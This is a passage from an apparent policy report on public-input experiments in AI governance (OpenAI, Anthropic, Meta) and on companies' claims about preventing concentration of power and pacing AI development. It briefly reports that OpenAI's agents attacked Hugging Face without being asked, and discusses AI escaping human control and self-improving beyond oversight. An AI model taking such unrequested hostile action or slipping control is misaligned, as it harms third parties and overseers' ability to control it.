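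In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit organization offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" through a transparent process. OpenAI's later exercises did not meet this definition.

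Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams, each of which had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings and code. OpenAI supplied eight questions, and teams could also write their own. OpenAI's questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support, and whether an image generator asked for "a CEO" should show a variety of people.

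OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported what the teams had learned:

- Many teams found that public views changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next.
- Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and therefore more supportive of how models behaved.
- A team from Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages.
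- The Collective Dialogues team always found a small group who strongly opposed stopping a chatbot from answering certain questions. A majority vote simply overruled them.

The same team had more success when it looked for policies that opposing groups could both accept. All the guidelines it produced with American participants, even those on vaccines, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

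The first finding is the most awkward for any company that wants to cite public support for its rules, because if opinions change that quickly, a single survey is a poor guide to what people will want a year later. Participants seem to have recognized this, since a clause calling for regular updates to the chosen policy had 85% support on average.

OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape models. The company did not announce any change to a model's rules as a result of the grants.

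### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic went further and worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs experiments in public input into AI, to train a model on what the public had asked for. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the method in detail.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. The organizers accepted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter had submitted off-topic or nonsensical statements. The sample therefore represented Americans who already followed AI and left out many people whom chatbots would affect.

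Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers started with 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP then removed statements that were hateful, duplicated, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275. The team kept the most widely supported of these and merged similar ones to produce 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution.

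One of the 75 shows how the process worked from start to finish:

1. **Statements.** The pool included three similar requests about disability. One asked for AI to be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities", another for it to be accessible, and a third for it to be understanding.
2. **Votes.** Other participants voted on each statement. Polis then sorted voters into groups with similar voting patterns and found two, one nearly twice the size of the other.
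3. **Selection.** The team scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of group A that agreed by the share of group B that agreed. The cutoff was effectively 0.723, and all three statements passed.
4. **Merging.** Three researchers separately looked for duplicates, then settled their differences. They combined the three requests into one.
5. **Rewording.** The combined statement became an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".
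6. **Training.** A grader model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The chatbot then learned to write answers like the ones the grader preferred.

The score in step 3 is called *group-aware consensus*. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and gets in. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 70% of the smaller one does, the statement scores 0.70 and stays out, although about 90% of all voters agree with it. With two groups, a statement needs at least 72.3% support in each to get in.

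*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which slightly undersells it because the larger group could not impose a rule on the smaller one. But the score protects only the groups the software finds. People with disabilities are unlikely to vote alike on statements unrelated to disability, so they would probably be spread across both groups and could not block a rule that was bad for them. Huang and colleagues also chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their results don't show how disabled participants voted on these statements.

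### What the public's rules did to the model

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both the public's constitution and Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The public's list includes a preference for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

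Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions and compared them. Elo scores convert people's choices between two models into points, and here an older model, Claude Instant 1.2, has a score of zero.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
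| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The only notable difference in the table is in harmlessness, and it is small. A 22-point lead means that people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, whereas the earlier blog post, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, had reported no significant difference. (Their table labels the scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but they discuss them as harmlessness.)

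The clearest benefit was in a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a particularly large improvement on disability that the disability principle may explain. Since the two models differed only in their constitutions, the public's rules as a whole probably caused the improvement, but the test can't show which rule was responsible.

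On political opinions, the public's model, whose rules were written by Americans, gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in surveys, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may well want an impartial chatbot even though they have opinions themselves, so this result isn't a failure.

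Some rules had effects that voters probably did not expect. One principle favored the "least scary" response, and the public's model refused a request for a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Another principle favored responses that show learning from mistakes, and the public's model wrote that it continuously learned and improved. The other model correctly wrote that it could not learn new things on its own.

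Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that participants voted on short abstract statements without seeing examples of what a model would do with them. The model also had to resolve conflicts between principles, such as the one between "least scary" and "as helpful to the user as possible" in the story.

They had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution either. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later thought was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The disability rule, for example, could affect the model's training only when the two answers to a prompt differed in a way the rule covered.

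### Agreement and what it leaves out

Participants agreed more than the American political climate would suggest. Huang and colleagues scored how divided participants were over each statement, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split), and the median was 0.25. If nobody passed on a statement, a score of 0.25 means about 87% took one side and 13% took the other. Huang and colleagues took the low median as a sign that public input into AI could overcome partisan divides.

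People agreed partly because the statements they voted on were general. Hardly anyone objects to a chatbot being respectful, but people may still disagree about whether a particular answer is respectful. The selection rule then removed most of the remaining disputed statements. For example, it excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups.

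That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the disagreements for which people most need a fair procedure. The public's constitution gives a model little guidance when a user asks about a conflict between liberty and the common good.

### What Anthropic adopted

The disability principle is the only part of the exercise that clearly reached a product. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the company took a principle encouraging respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024. That is only one principle out of 75, though about half of the ideas were already in Anthropic's list.

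In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic wrote that it had sought feedback from external experts and earlier versions of Claude, and would probably seek more from experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. It did not mention a new public input exercise.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Abiri praises the seriousness of Anthropic's 79-page document but finds it frustrating. He argues that Anthropic had shown public input to be feasible, then incorporated none of the lessons into the document. In his view, publishing the rules provides transparency but not legitimacy, because it lets people see what Anthropic decided without making the company accountable to them.

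Abiri's main point is right, but he overstates two details. He treats the 50% overlap between the two constitutions as 50% divergence, though some of the public's distinctive ideas were minor, such as preferring the more "convenient" response. He also writes that the company's product arm ignored the evidence, which overlooks the principle in Claude 3.

Anthropic also had a technical reason to change the format. It had concluded that models behave better in unfamiliar situations when they are given the reasons for a rule. The 2023 method, a vote on one-line statements, does not produce reasons, so it suited the new format less well. The public could still contribute through discussion. For example, a citizens' panel could draft the passages on political topics and explain its choices.

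### Meta's community forums

In October 2023, Meta held an online community forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They read background material, talked in small groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Comparing the two surveys shows how people's views change once they have had time to think, which a single vote on Polis cannot show.

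The questions were about chatbots, including where they should get their advice and how human they should seem. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users are informed. That condition is more useful to a designer than a yes or no. But Meta had chosen the subject, and it treated the results as advice.

### Showing people examples

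OpenAI's Collective Alignment team took a third approach in 2025 and asked people to judge actual answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

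People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is limited evidence of agreement with the Model Spec because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the rules. OpenAI also chose all the prompts.

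OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle responses from far more people.

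OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, practical constraints and changes already under way. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The proposals it did not adopt included requests for tailored political content and for erotica, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

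OpenAI had a good reason to be careful, because participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive political message may not have considered what happens when a campaign orders a million of them. But this caution also meant that public input had the least effect where it differed most from the company's view. When participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI decided whether they were right. It also did not ask participants whether its final wording matched what they meant.

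In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same survey. It contains about 15,000 criteria that people rated or wrote for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. Under the shorter version, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. This version omits the explicit moral objection, which participants had on average rated positively.

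Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Given two answers, individuals preferred the one that scored higher on the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A rule that faithfully reflects public opinion will therefore still often produce answers that a particular user dislikes. OpenAI gives this as a reason for also letting people personalize its models.

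### What was on the ballot

Whoever chooses the questions strongly influences the result. OpenAI listed the questions for its grants and wrote the prompts for its survey, and Meta chose the subject of its forum. Collective Constitutional AI gave participants the most freedom, because they could add their own statements after voting on a few dozen.

But the organizers could still remove statements they considered out of scope. For example, they removed a proposal to restrict access to AI for people with criminal records. Even if this was a bad idea, it concerned who gets to use AI, one of the basic questions about democratizing it. They also removed a request that AI report illegal activity, because rewriting a constitution would not give the model the means to do so.

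None of the exercises set binding rules for a company's products. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its grant experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now", and it kept the final decision on the Model Spec in 2025. Anthropic came closest, since votes and a numerical cutoff largely determined the content of the public's constitution, but the company used it to train only a small research model. Anthropic's official constitution does not fully cover some of its specialized models, so a public version might not have covered them either.

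The public also never voted on whether to release a model, how fast to develop the next one, or who should get the money. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but none of its eight questions was about deployment. It said it limited the grants to model behavior because it could test changes in behavior directly, and acknowledged that democratic processes could also address economic impact and the distribution of benefits.

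That is a fair reason for starting with behavior, but it became less convincing as companies kept making major release decisions, including OpenAI's publication of gpt-oss and Meta's closed launch of Muse Spark, without putting any of them to a panel like these.

A thousand members of the public probably can't judge the risk of a biological attack in a short survey, and companies could object to consulting them for that reason. Over several days with expert briefings, the same people could at least weigh the evidence and say how much risk they would accept for which benefits, much as juries decide cases that involve forensic science. A better objection is that elected governments should make such decisions, not a panel that a company recruits and pays for, though this also applies to a company making the decision by itself.

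### Participation-washing

Critics use the term *participation-washing* for consultations that make an organization look democratic without giving participants real influence. Mona Sloane and co-authors warned machine learning researchers about it in 2020, and OpenAI's grant announcement listed it among the things that can undermine a democratic process.

The strongest evidence for the charge is in the instructions for Anthropic's 2023 exercise, which said that the organizers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that people who voted would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Participants could reasonably have thought they were writing rules for Claude. Most of their rules were used only in an experiment, although the disability principle made the promise partly true.

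In a policy memo, Anthropic wrote that the method "increases representation, accountability, and transparency". The transparency claim is justified, since the company published the votes, the code and both constitutions. Representation also improved, within the limits of the sample. The accountability claim is much weaker, because participants had no way to object if Anthropic used their rules badly or not at all.

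Henrik Skaug Sætra and co-authors have asked people who use the language of democracy about AI to name the model of democracy they mean. This is useful because the exercises followed different models. Huang and colleagues contrast the formulas of social choice theory with *deliberative theory*, which emphasizes discussion and the weighing of arguments. Polis is meant to do some of both. Participants in the Anthropic exercise read and voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, so in practice it was mostly social choice, even though Anthropic called it an "online deliberation process".

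Meta's forum followed the deliberative model, and OpenAI moved between the two models. OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process required participants to deliberate and make the decision. In its 2025 survey, individuals ranked answers on their own and the company decided. The survey was therefore not a democratic process by OpenAI's own definition, though it was good research into what people want. OpenAI mostly called it "public input" and "collective alignment", which are more accurate names. However, OpenAI has also written that mechanisms like this help "keep humanity in control" of how AI is used, which is a strong claim for a survey that the company can overrule.

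The organizers have answered much of this criticism themselves. OpenAI called its grants a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. It listed doubts about legitimacy among the survey's limitations, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated parts. Huang and colleagues wrote that they did not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and warned that their work could distract from public input into companies' larger decisions. CIP was more excited about the process than the resulting model, and hoped that communities around the world would use the process to train their own models.

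These replies clear the researchers of most of the charge, since they published their data and described their doubts. The charge fits the companies better when they cite such exercises as evidence that the public helps govern AI. No company is yet known to have adopted a rule it opposed because the public voted for it. Anthropic had no obvious reason to resist a principle about disability, and OpenAI turned down the requests that worried it.

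Abiri's proposal, "Public Constitutional AI", would give the public that power. Citizens would help draft the principles, and he suggests that public bodies could interpret them in particular cases while regulators required developers to train their most advanced models to follow them. The 2023 experiment shows that a thousand people can help draft principles online. Interpreting and enforcing them this way would need a government, and several governments would have to agree if the models were used in many countries. OpenAI promised in April 2026 that key decisions about AI would be made through democratic processes, but a company cannot set up government authority over itself by surveying the public.

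## Spreading power as a company's stated purpose

In April 2026, Altman promised that AI laboratories would not make the key decisions about AI alone, saying he wanted to stop AI from concentrating power. Preventing concentration of power is the fourth thing companies mean by "democratizing AI". *Concentration of power* means that a few companies, governments or people gain control over others through advanced AI.

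It is much harder to check whether a company is preventing concentration of power than to count a cloud company's customers or the downloads of published weights, because the aim describes an outcome for society without specifying what the company must do. People who share the aim can disagree about whether to publish a model, slow its development or ask for regulation. OpenAI and Meta both adopted the aim in 2026 and drew quite different conclusions from it.

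### From the Charter to the principles

OpenAI first made a commitment about power in its 2018 Charter, a one-page statement of how it would pursue AGI. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first).

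OpenAI's Charter did not mention democracy. It committed the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but left OpenAI to judge which uses did so and did not specify how much concentration was acceptable. It was more specific in promising that OpenAI would stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

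OpenAI also wrote in its public Charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Sutskever had privately told Musk much the same thing two years earlier.

In the 2026 principles, Altman promised to use his two requirements, access for everyone and democratic decisions, to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few." In 2018 OpenAI had treated the concentration of power partly as something it might cause by enabling the wrong uses, whereas Altman now described it as a tendency of the technology that OpenAI would resist.

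The requirement about democratic decisions had a partial precedent in OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for people around the world to decide AI's limits and default behavior democratically. It admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and Altman did not name one in 2026 either.

Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI's new principles omit the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He did not say that the principles replaced the Charter, so OpenAI may still consider itself bound by the promise.

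Whether the omission is a loss depends on whether one is more afraid of accidents or of a single organization controlling AGI. The 2018 promise would have ended a dangerous race by merging two leading projects into one, which is much more reassuring about the first danger than the second. Altman had the second in mind that April, when he wrote on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it. His solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

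### Two halves of a policy agenda

OpenAI (2026) turned the principles into requests to governments in a public policy agenda dated 3 June. The agenda reprinted only the first sentence of each principle, omitting Altman's words about access and democratic decisions, but its proposals still support both.

| Aim | Proposals in the agenda |
|---|---|
| Access for everyone | Free ChatGPT; teaching AI literacy; AI tools, broadband and devices for schools and libraries; regional hubs that link employers, unions and colleges; help for small businesses; trusted access to cyber defence tools |
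| Decisions by democratic processes | Compulsory government evaluations of the most capable models; independent assessors; public reporting, whistleblower protection and penalties, as in some state laws; audits of safety for teenagers; possibly international governance bodies |
| Sharing the gains | Portable benefits, tax changes and public wealth funds, as ideas to develop further |

The access proposals are the easier ones for OpenAI. It already offers ChatGPT for free, and most of the other access proposals ask governments to pay for training and equipment that would also bring OpenAI more users. OpenAI reports as many women as men among its users, and more people earning under $100,000 than over, which is some evidence that use is spreading beyond the well-off.

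The proposals on public decisions go further than any of the companies' surveys and forums, because an agency of an elected government would do the testing. OpenAI wants Congress to require evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works with AI companies on testing. It also wants CAISI to monitor progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But OpenAI did not propose giving CAISI the power to block a release, which Anthropic had asked for governments to have.

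OpenAI also wants the federal framework, once it exists, to override state laws on the same risks. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow, especially for small developers. But the laws OpenAI praises as models came from California, New York and Illinois, and overriding them would leave fewer elected bodies with a say. Overriding state laws is reasonable if the federal rules are at least as strong, which OpenAI can't guarantee.

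The agenda proposes no competition law measures, such as rules on mergers, market share or who may own computing power, although these are the usual tools of governments worried about private power. OpenAI notes that its list is not exhaustive.

### What the principles justify

Altman openly used the principles to explain decisions that people found odd. He listed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", integrating vertically (owning more of the steps between the data center and the product), and pushing to build data centers around the world. According to ThePrint, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, while its revenue was running at roughly $40 billion a year.

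He attributed these decisions to his third principle, universal prosperity, rather than to democratization. But they also affect access, because OpenAI needs a great deal of hardware to offer a capable model to more than a billion people, and cheaper infrastructure should make AI cheaper.

The same purchases also put more of the world's computing power under one company's control. They can lower prices for users while making it harder for new companies to compete. A company that says it is buying computers to spread AI therefore has a good argument that more people will use AI, but a weak one that power will be spread more widely.

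Under "empowerment", another of Altman's principles, OpenAI would give users "very broad latitude", start cautiously when unsure and relax the limits as evidence came in. Under "resilience", he called for expanding iterative deployment. Both principles support continuing to release products and gradually loosening their restrictions, and OpenAI decides what counts as enough evidence.

Altman had written that OpenAI might sometimes have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. It did so that summer, announcing in its newsletter that it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards.

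The Decoder read Altman's line about decisions "not just made by AI labs" as an indirect jab at Anthropic, which in February 2026 had refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models. Desmarais reports that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the military. On The Decoder's reading, the line implies that a lab exercises power it should not have when it forbids an elected government certain uses of its models. The argument has some force, but a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens also concentrates power, and elections only partly protect against that. OpenAI's 2018 Charter would have required the company to consider how the government would use its models.

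### One provider for everyone

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* objects that OpenAI could remain a central provider and still call itself decentralizing. To take an extreme case, if OpenAI gave everyone on Earth the same excellent model and nobody else sold one, OpenAI could still raise the price, change how the model discussed an election or close someone's account, and the user would have nowhere else to go.

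In that world, democratic decisions would have to be the sole limit on OpenAI's power, and Altman had described that half of the principle only vaguely. The Decoder also wondered how this could work while AI companies were spending millions on lobbying through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money.

OpenAI has since given a better answer. On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that a good future could not be one in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability". In September, Altman told Axios that OpenAI did not want to be the only company (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). By 30 November, OpenAI was counting competition among the things that help "prevent a concentration of power" (*People must remain in control of the future*). This supplies the alternative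 that The Decoder had found missing in April.

The June standard is demanding, and OpenAI does not yet meet it. OpenAI is one of a handful of companies that train the most capable models. Achieving its goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" would not change that if the AGI ran on OpenAI's computers. Three or four such providers would be better than a monopoly because unhappy customers could leave, but a few institutions would still control most of the capability.

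OpenAI has at least hired people to study the problem. *Introducing Intelligence Age* presents OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which asks how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights once AI becomes transformative. The piece gives Ball's personal view and opens with James Madison's question about whether anyone can trust "parchment barriers" against people seeking power. Madison was writing about constitutions, but his doubt applies at least as well to a company's principles, which the company can rewrite by itself.

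### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg based his theory of AI safety entirely on preventing the concentration of power. He made the argument in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), and at much greater length in his August essay. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discussed.

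He argued that because people disagree about what is good, a single superintelligence would have to favor some people's values over others': "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". In his view, no amount of technical work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) could fix this, because the problem is conflict between people. Safety would have to come from many people and institutions with strong AI checking one another, as they do in a democracy.

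His best illustration was a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He argued similarly that one person with superhuman hacking abilities could break into almost anything, but that systems would be better protected if everyone had those abilities.

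The essay is persuasive about the danger of a single superintelligence and gives a good reason to want several strong developers. Its remedy has more problems, some of which come from other parts of the essay.

Giving people the same model does not give them the same power, because a model can do more with more computing power. Zuckerberg relied on this when he argued that police and other defenders would stay ahead of criminals by using "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, a rich litigant's AI lawyer would think for longer than a poor litigant's. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction additional computing power, which would go to whoever will pay most. A lawsuit would therefore be fairer than if only one side had a superintelligent lawyer, but the two sides would still not be equal.

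Zuckerberg admitted that recursive self-improvement was a difficulty. A system that learned to use its hardware 100 times more efficiently could, he wrote, have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. With 5% of that computing power, for example, it would do about five times as much work as everyone else combined. He hoped that several laboratories would reach this stage at around the same time, and proposed that companies commit the significant majority of their computing power to people's own goals.

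In the example, people had 95% of the hardware and still fell behind, so his proposal works only if the discovery spreads quickly to everyone else's computers. He thinks it would because rivals absorb innovations within months, but a few months could be a long time if the system kept improving. He accepted that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behavior.

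Zuckerberg opposed most restrictions. He wrote that restricting what individuals can do with AI "leads us down the path of centralization", and that a policy that delayed American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He proposed that laboratories give the government versions of new models still in training, along with engineers to help it repair important systems. This would replace a review before each release, so the public would not have to wait. The arrangement would greatly help defenders, but it would give the government no power to stop the release of a model it learned was dangerous.

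Critics mostly attacked the choice Zuckerberg offered. In a blog post, Daly called it a false choice between control by an elite few and distribution by Meta, and listed alternatives, including independent audits, liability for harmful products, rules for high-risk uses and public money for research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to pause advanced AI development, asked Chan and Ortutay what made Meta think that anyone could control something so much smarter than people. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's.

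Lane's point is about the problem of a single provider. A personal agent that reads someone's messages, manages their money and runs on Meta's servers gives Meta a good deal of power over that person. Zuckerberg's answer is a private mode that even Meta could not look into, like the encryption on WhatsApp. That would limit the company more effectively than a promise of good behavior. But in August it was still a plan, and Axios noted that Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, except those in a recently added incognito mode.

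### The dispute over pace

On the day Zuckerberg's newspaper article appeared, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They wrote that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They also wrote that no company or country could safely slow down alone because the others would overtake it. So they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

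The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this distinction explained why so many people could sign. The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,324 within days. An early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces had 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

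The statement did not mention the concentration of power, but a system that can slow every laboratory would give its operator power over all of them. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, addressed this when signing, writing that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress and that the public can't do so without information about training runs, internal use and risks. Wolfe's comment is the most concrete account anyone at OpenAI gave of the second half of Altman's principle.

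In a podcast interview on 23 August, Altman said he feared that AI might escape human control, but he also thought that this fear could lead to a few companies controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Some people were so worried, he said, that they felt "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei and as disagreement with heavier regulation. OpenAI had asked for compulsory federal testing in June, so Altman was probably objecting to how far others would go.

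Amodei answered the question of pace, though not the one about power, on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
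2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman replied within days. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he wanted to avoid two outcomes: losing control of the future to AI, and letting one person or company use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. Avoiding both meant "walking a narrow middle path". He accepted a slower pace than was possible, welcomed independent auditors, and said that OpenAI now wrote a *safety case* (a documented argument that something is safe enough) before training runs likely to make a model much more capable. He thought companies should begin without waiting for legislation. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest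 risks facing AI's future* that he also welcomed a federal safety framework.

By the end of November, Altman and Amodei were closer still. On 30 November, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could rise as safety measures improved. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a few hours earlier Amodei had called for a "speed limit" and announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Altman's worry about liberty in August was therefore about who would set limits, and did not commit him to opposing them.

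### Do safety restrictions concentrate power?

Zuckerberg and Altman each gave part of an argument that safety measures can cause the concentration they are supposed to guard against. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Fear of losing control of AI, or of terrorists using it, makes people willing to accept restrictions on who may build and use it.
2. Restrictions leave the strongest AI with a few approved companies and governments.
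3. Nobody else then has AI strong enough to check them.
4. Unchecked control of this kind is at least as dangerous as the harms that the restrictions prevent.
5. Society should therefore spread AI widely and be very reluctant to restrict it.

Altman would stop before the fifth step, which is closer to Zuckerberg's position.

The first premise is plausible, and the June shutdown of Fable 5 over a worry about hacking fits it.

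The second premise is the weakest, because restrictions differ a great deal in whom they bind.

| Restriction | Leading companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved customers may use the strongest models | Keep their models and help choose the customers | Get weaker versions |
| Tests before release, with small developers exempt | Bear the cost, and may have to delay | Mostly unaffected, but may lose access to some open weights |
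| A speed limit on the leaders only | Lose part of their lead | Can catch up |
| The same speed limit on everybody | Keep their positions | Can't overtake |

Tiered access concentrates power, while a speed limit on the leading companies spreads it. If a company with a three-month lead, roughly what the best public closed models have over open ones, paused for six weeks while everyone else continued, it would lose nearly half its lead.

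Coordinated pacing falls between these. Amodei wrote that it would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is a reason for them to agree and for outsiders to be suspicious. In most industries, competitors who agree to slow down their products are breaking competition law. That law exists to limit companies' power, so companies exempted from it should give something in return, such as public reports of what they agreed.

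The third premise is that only strong AI can check strong AI. This may become true, and Zuckerberg is right to plan for it. At present, courts, regulators, journalists and voters also check companies, and the government stopped Anthropic in June with a letter. The fourth premise depends on comparing two dangers that nobody can measure well. Altman did not rank them in September, and Zuckerberg ranked them the opposite way from Amodei, who gives much more weight to accidents and misuse. A careful person could hold either view, though the agents' attack on Hugging Face is evidence that the danger of losing control of AI is real.

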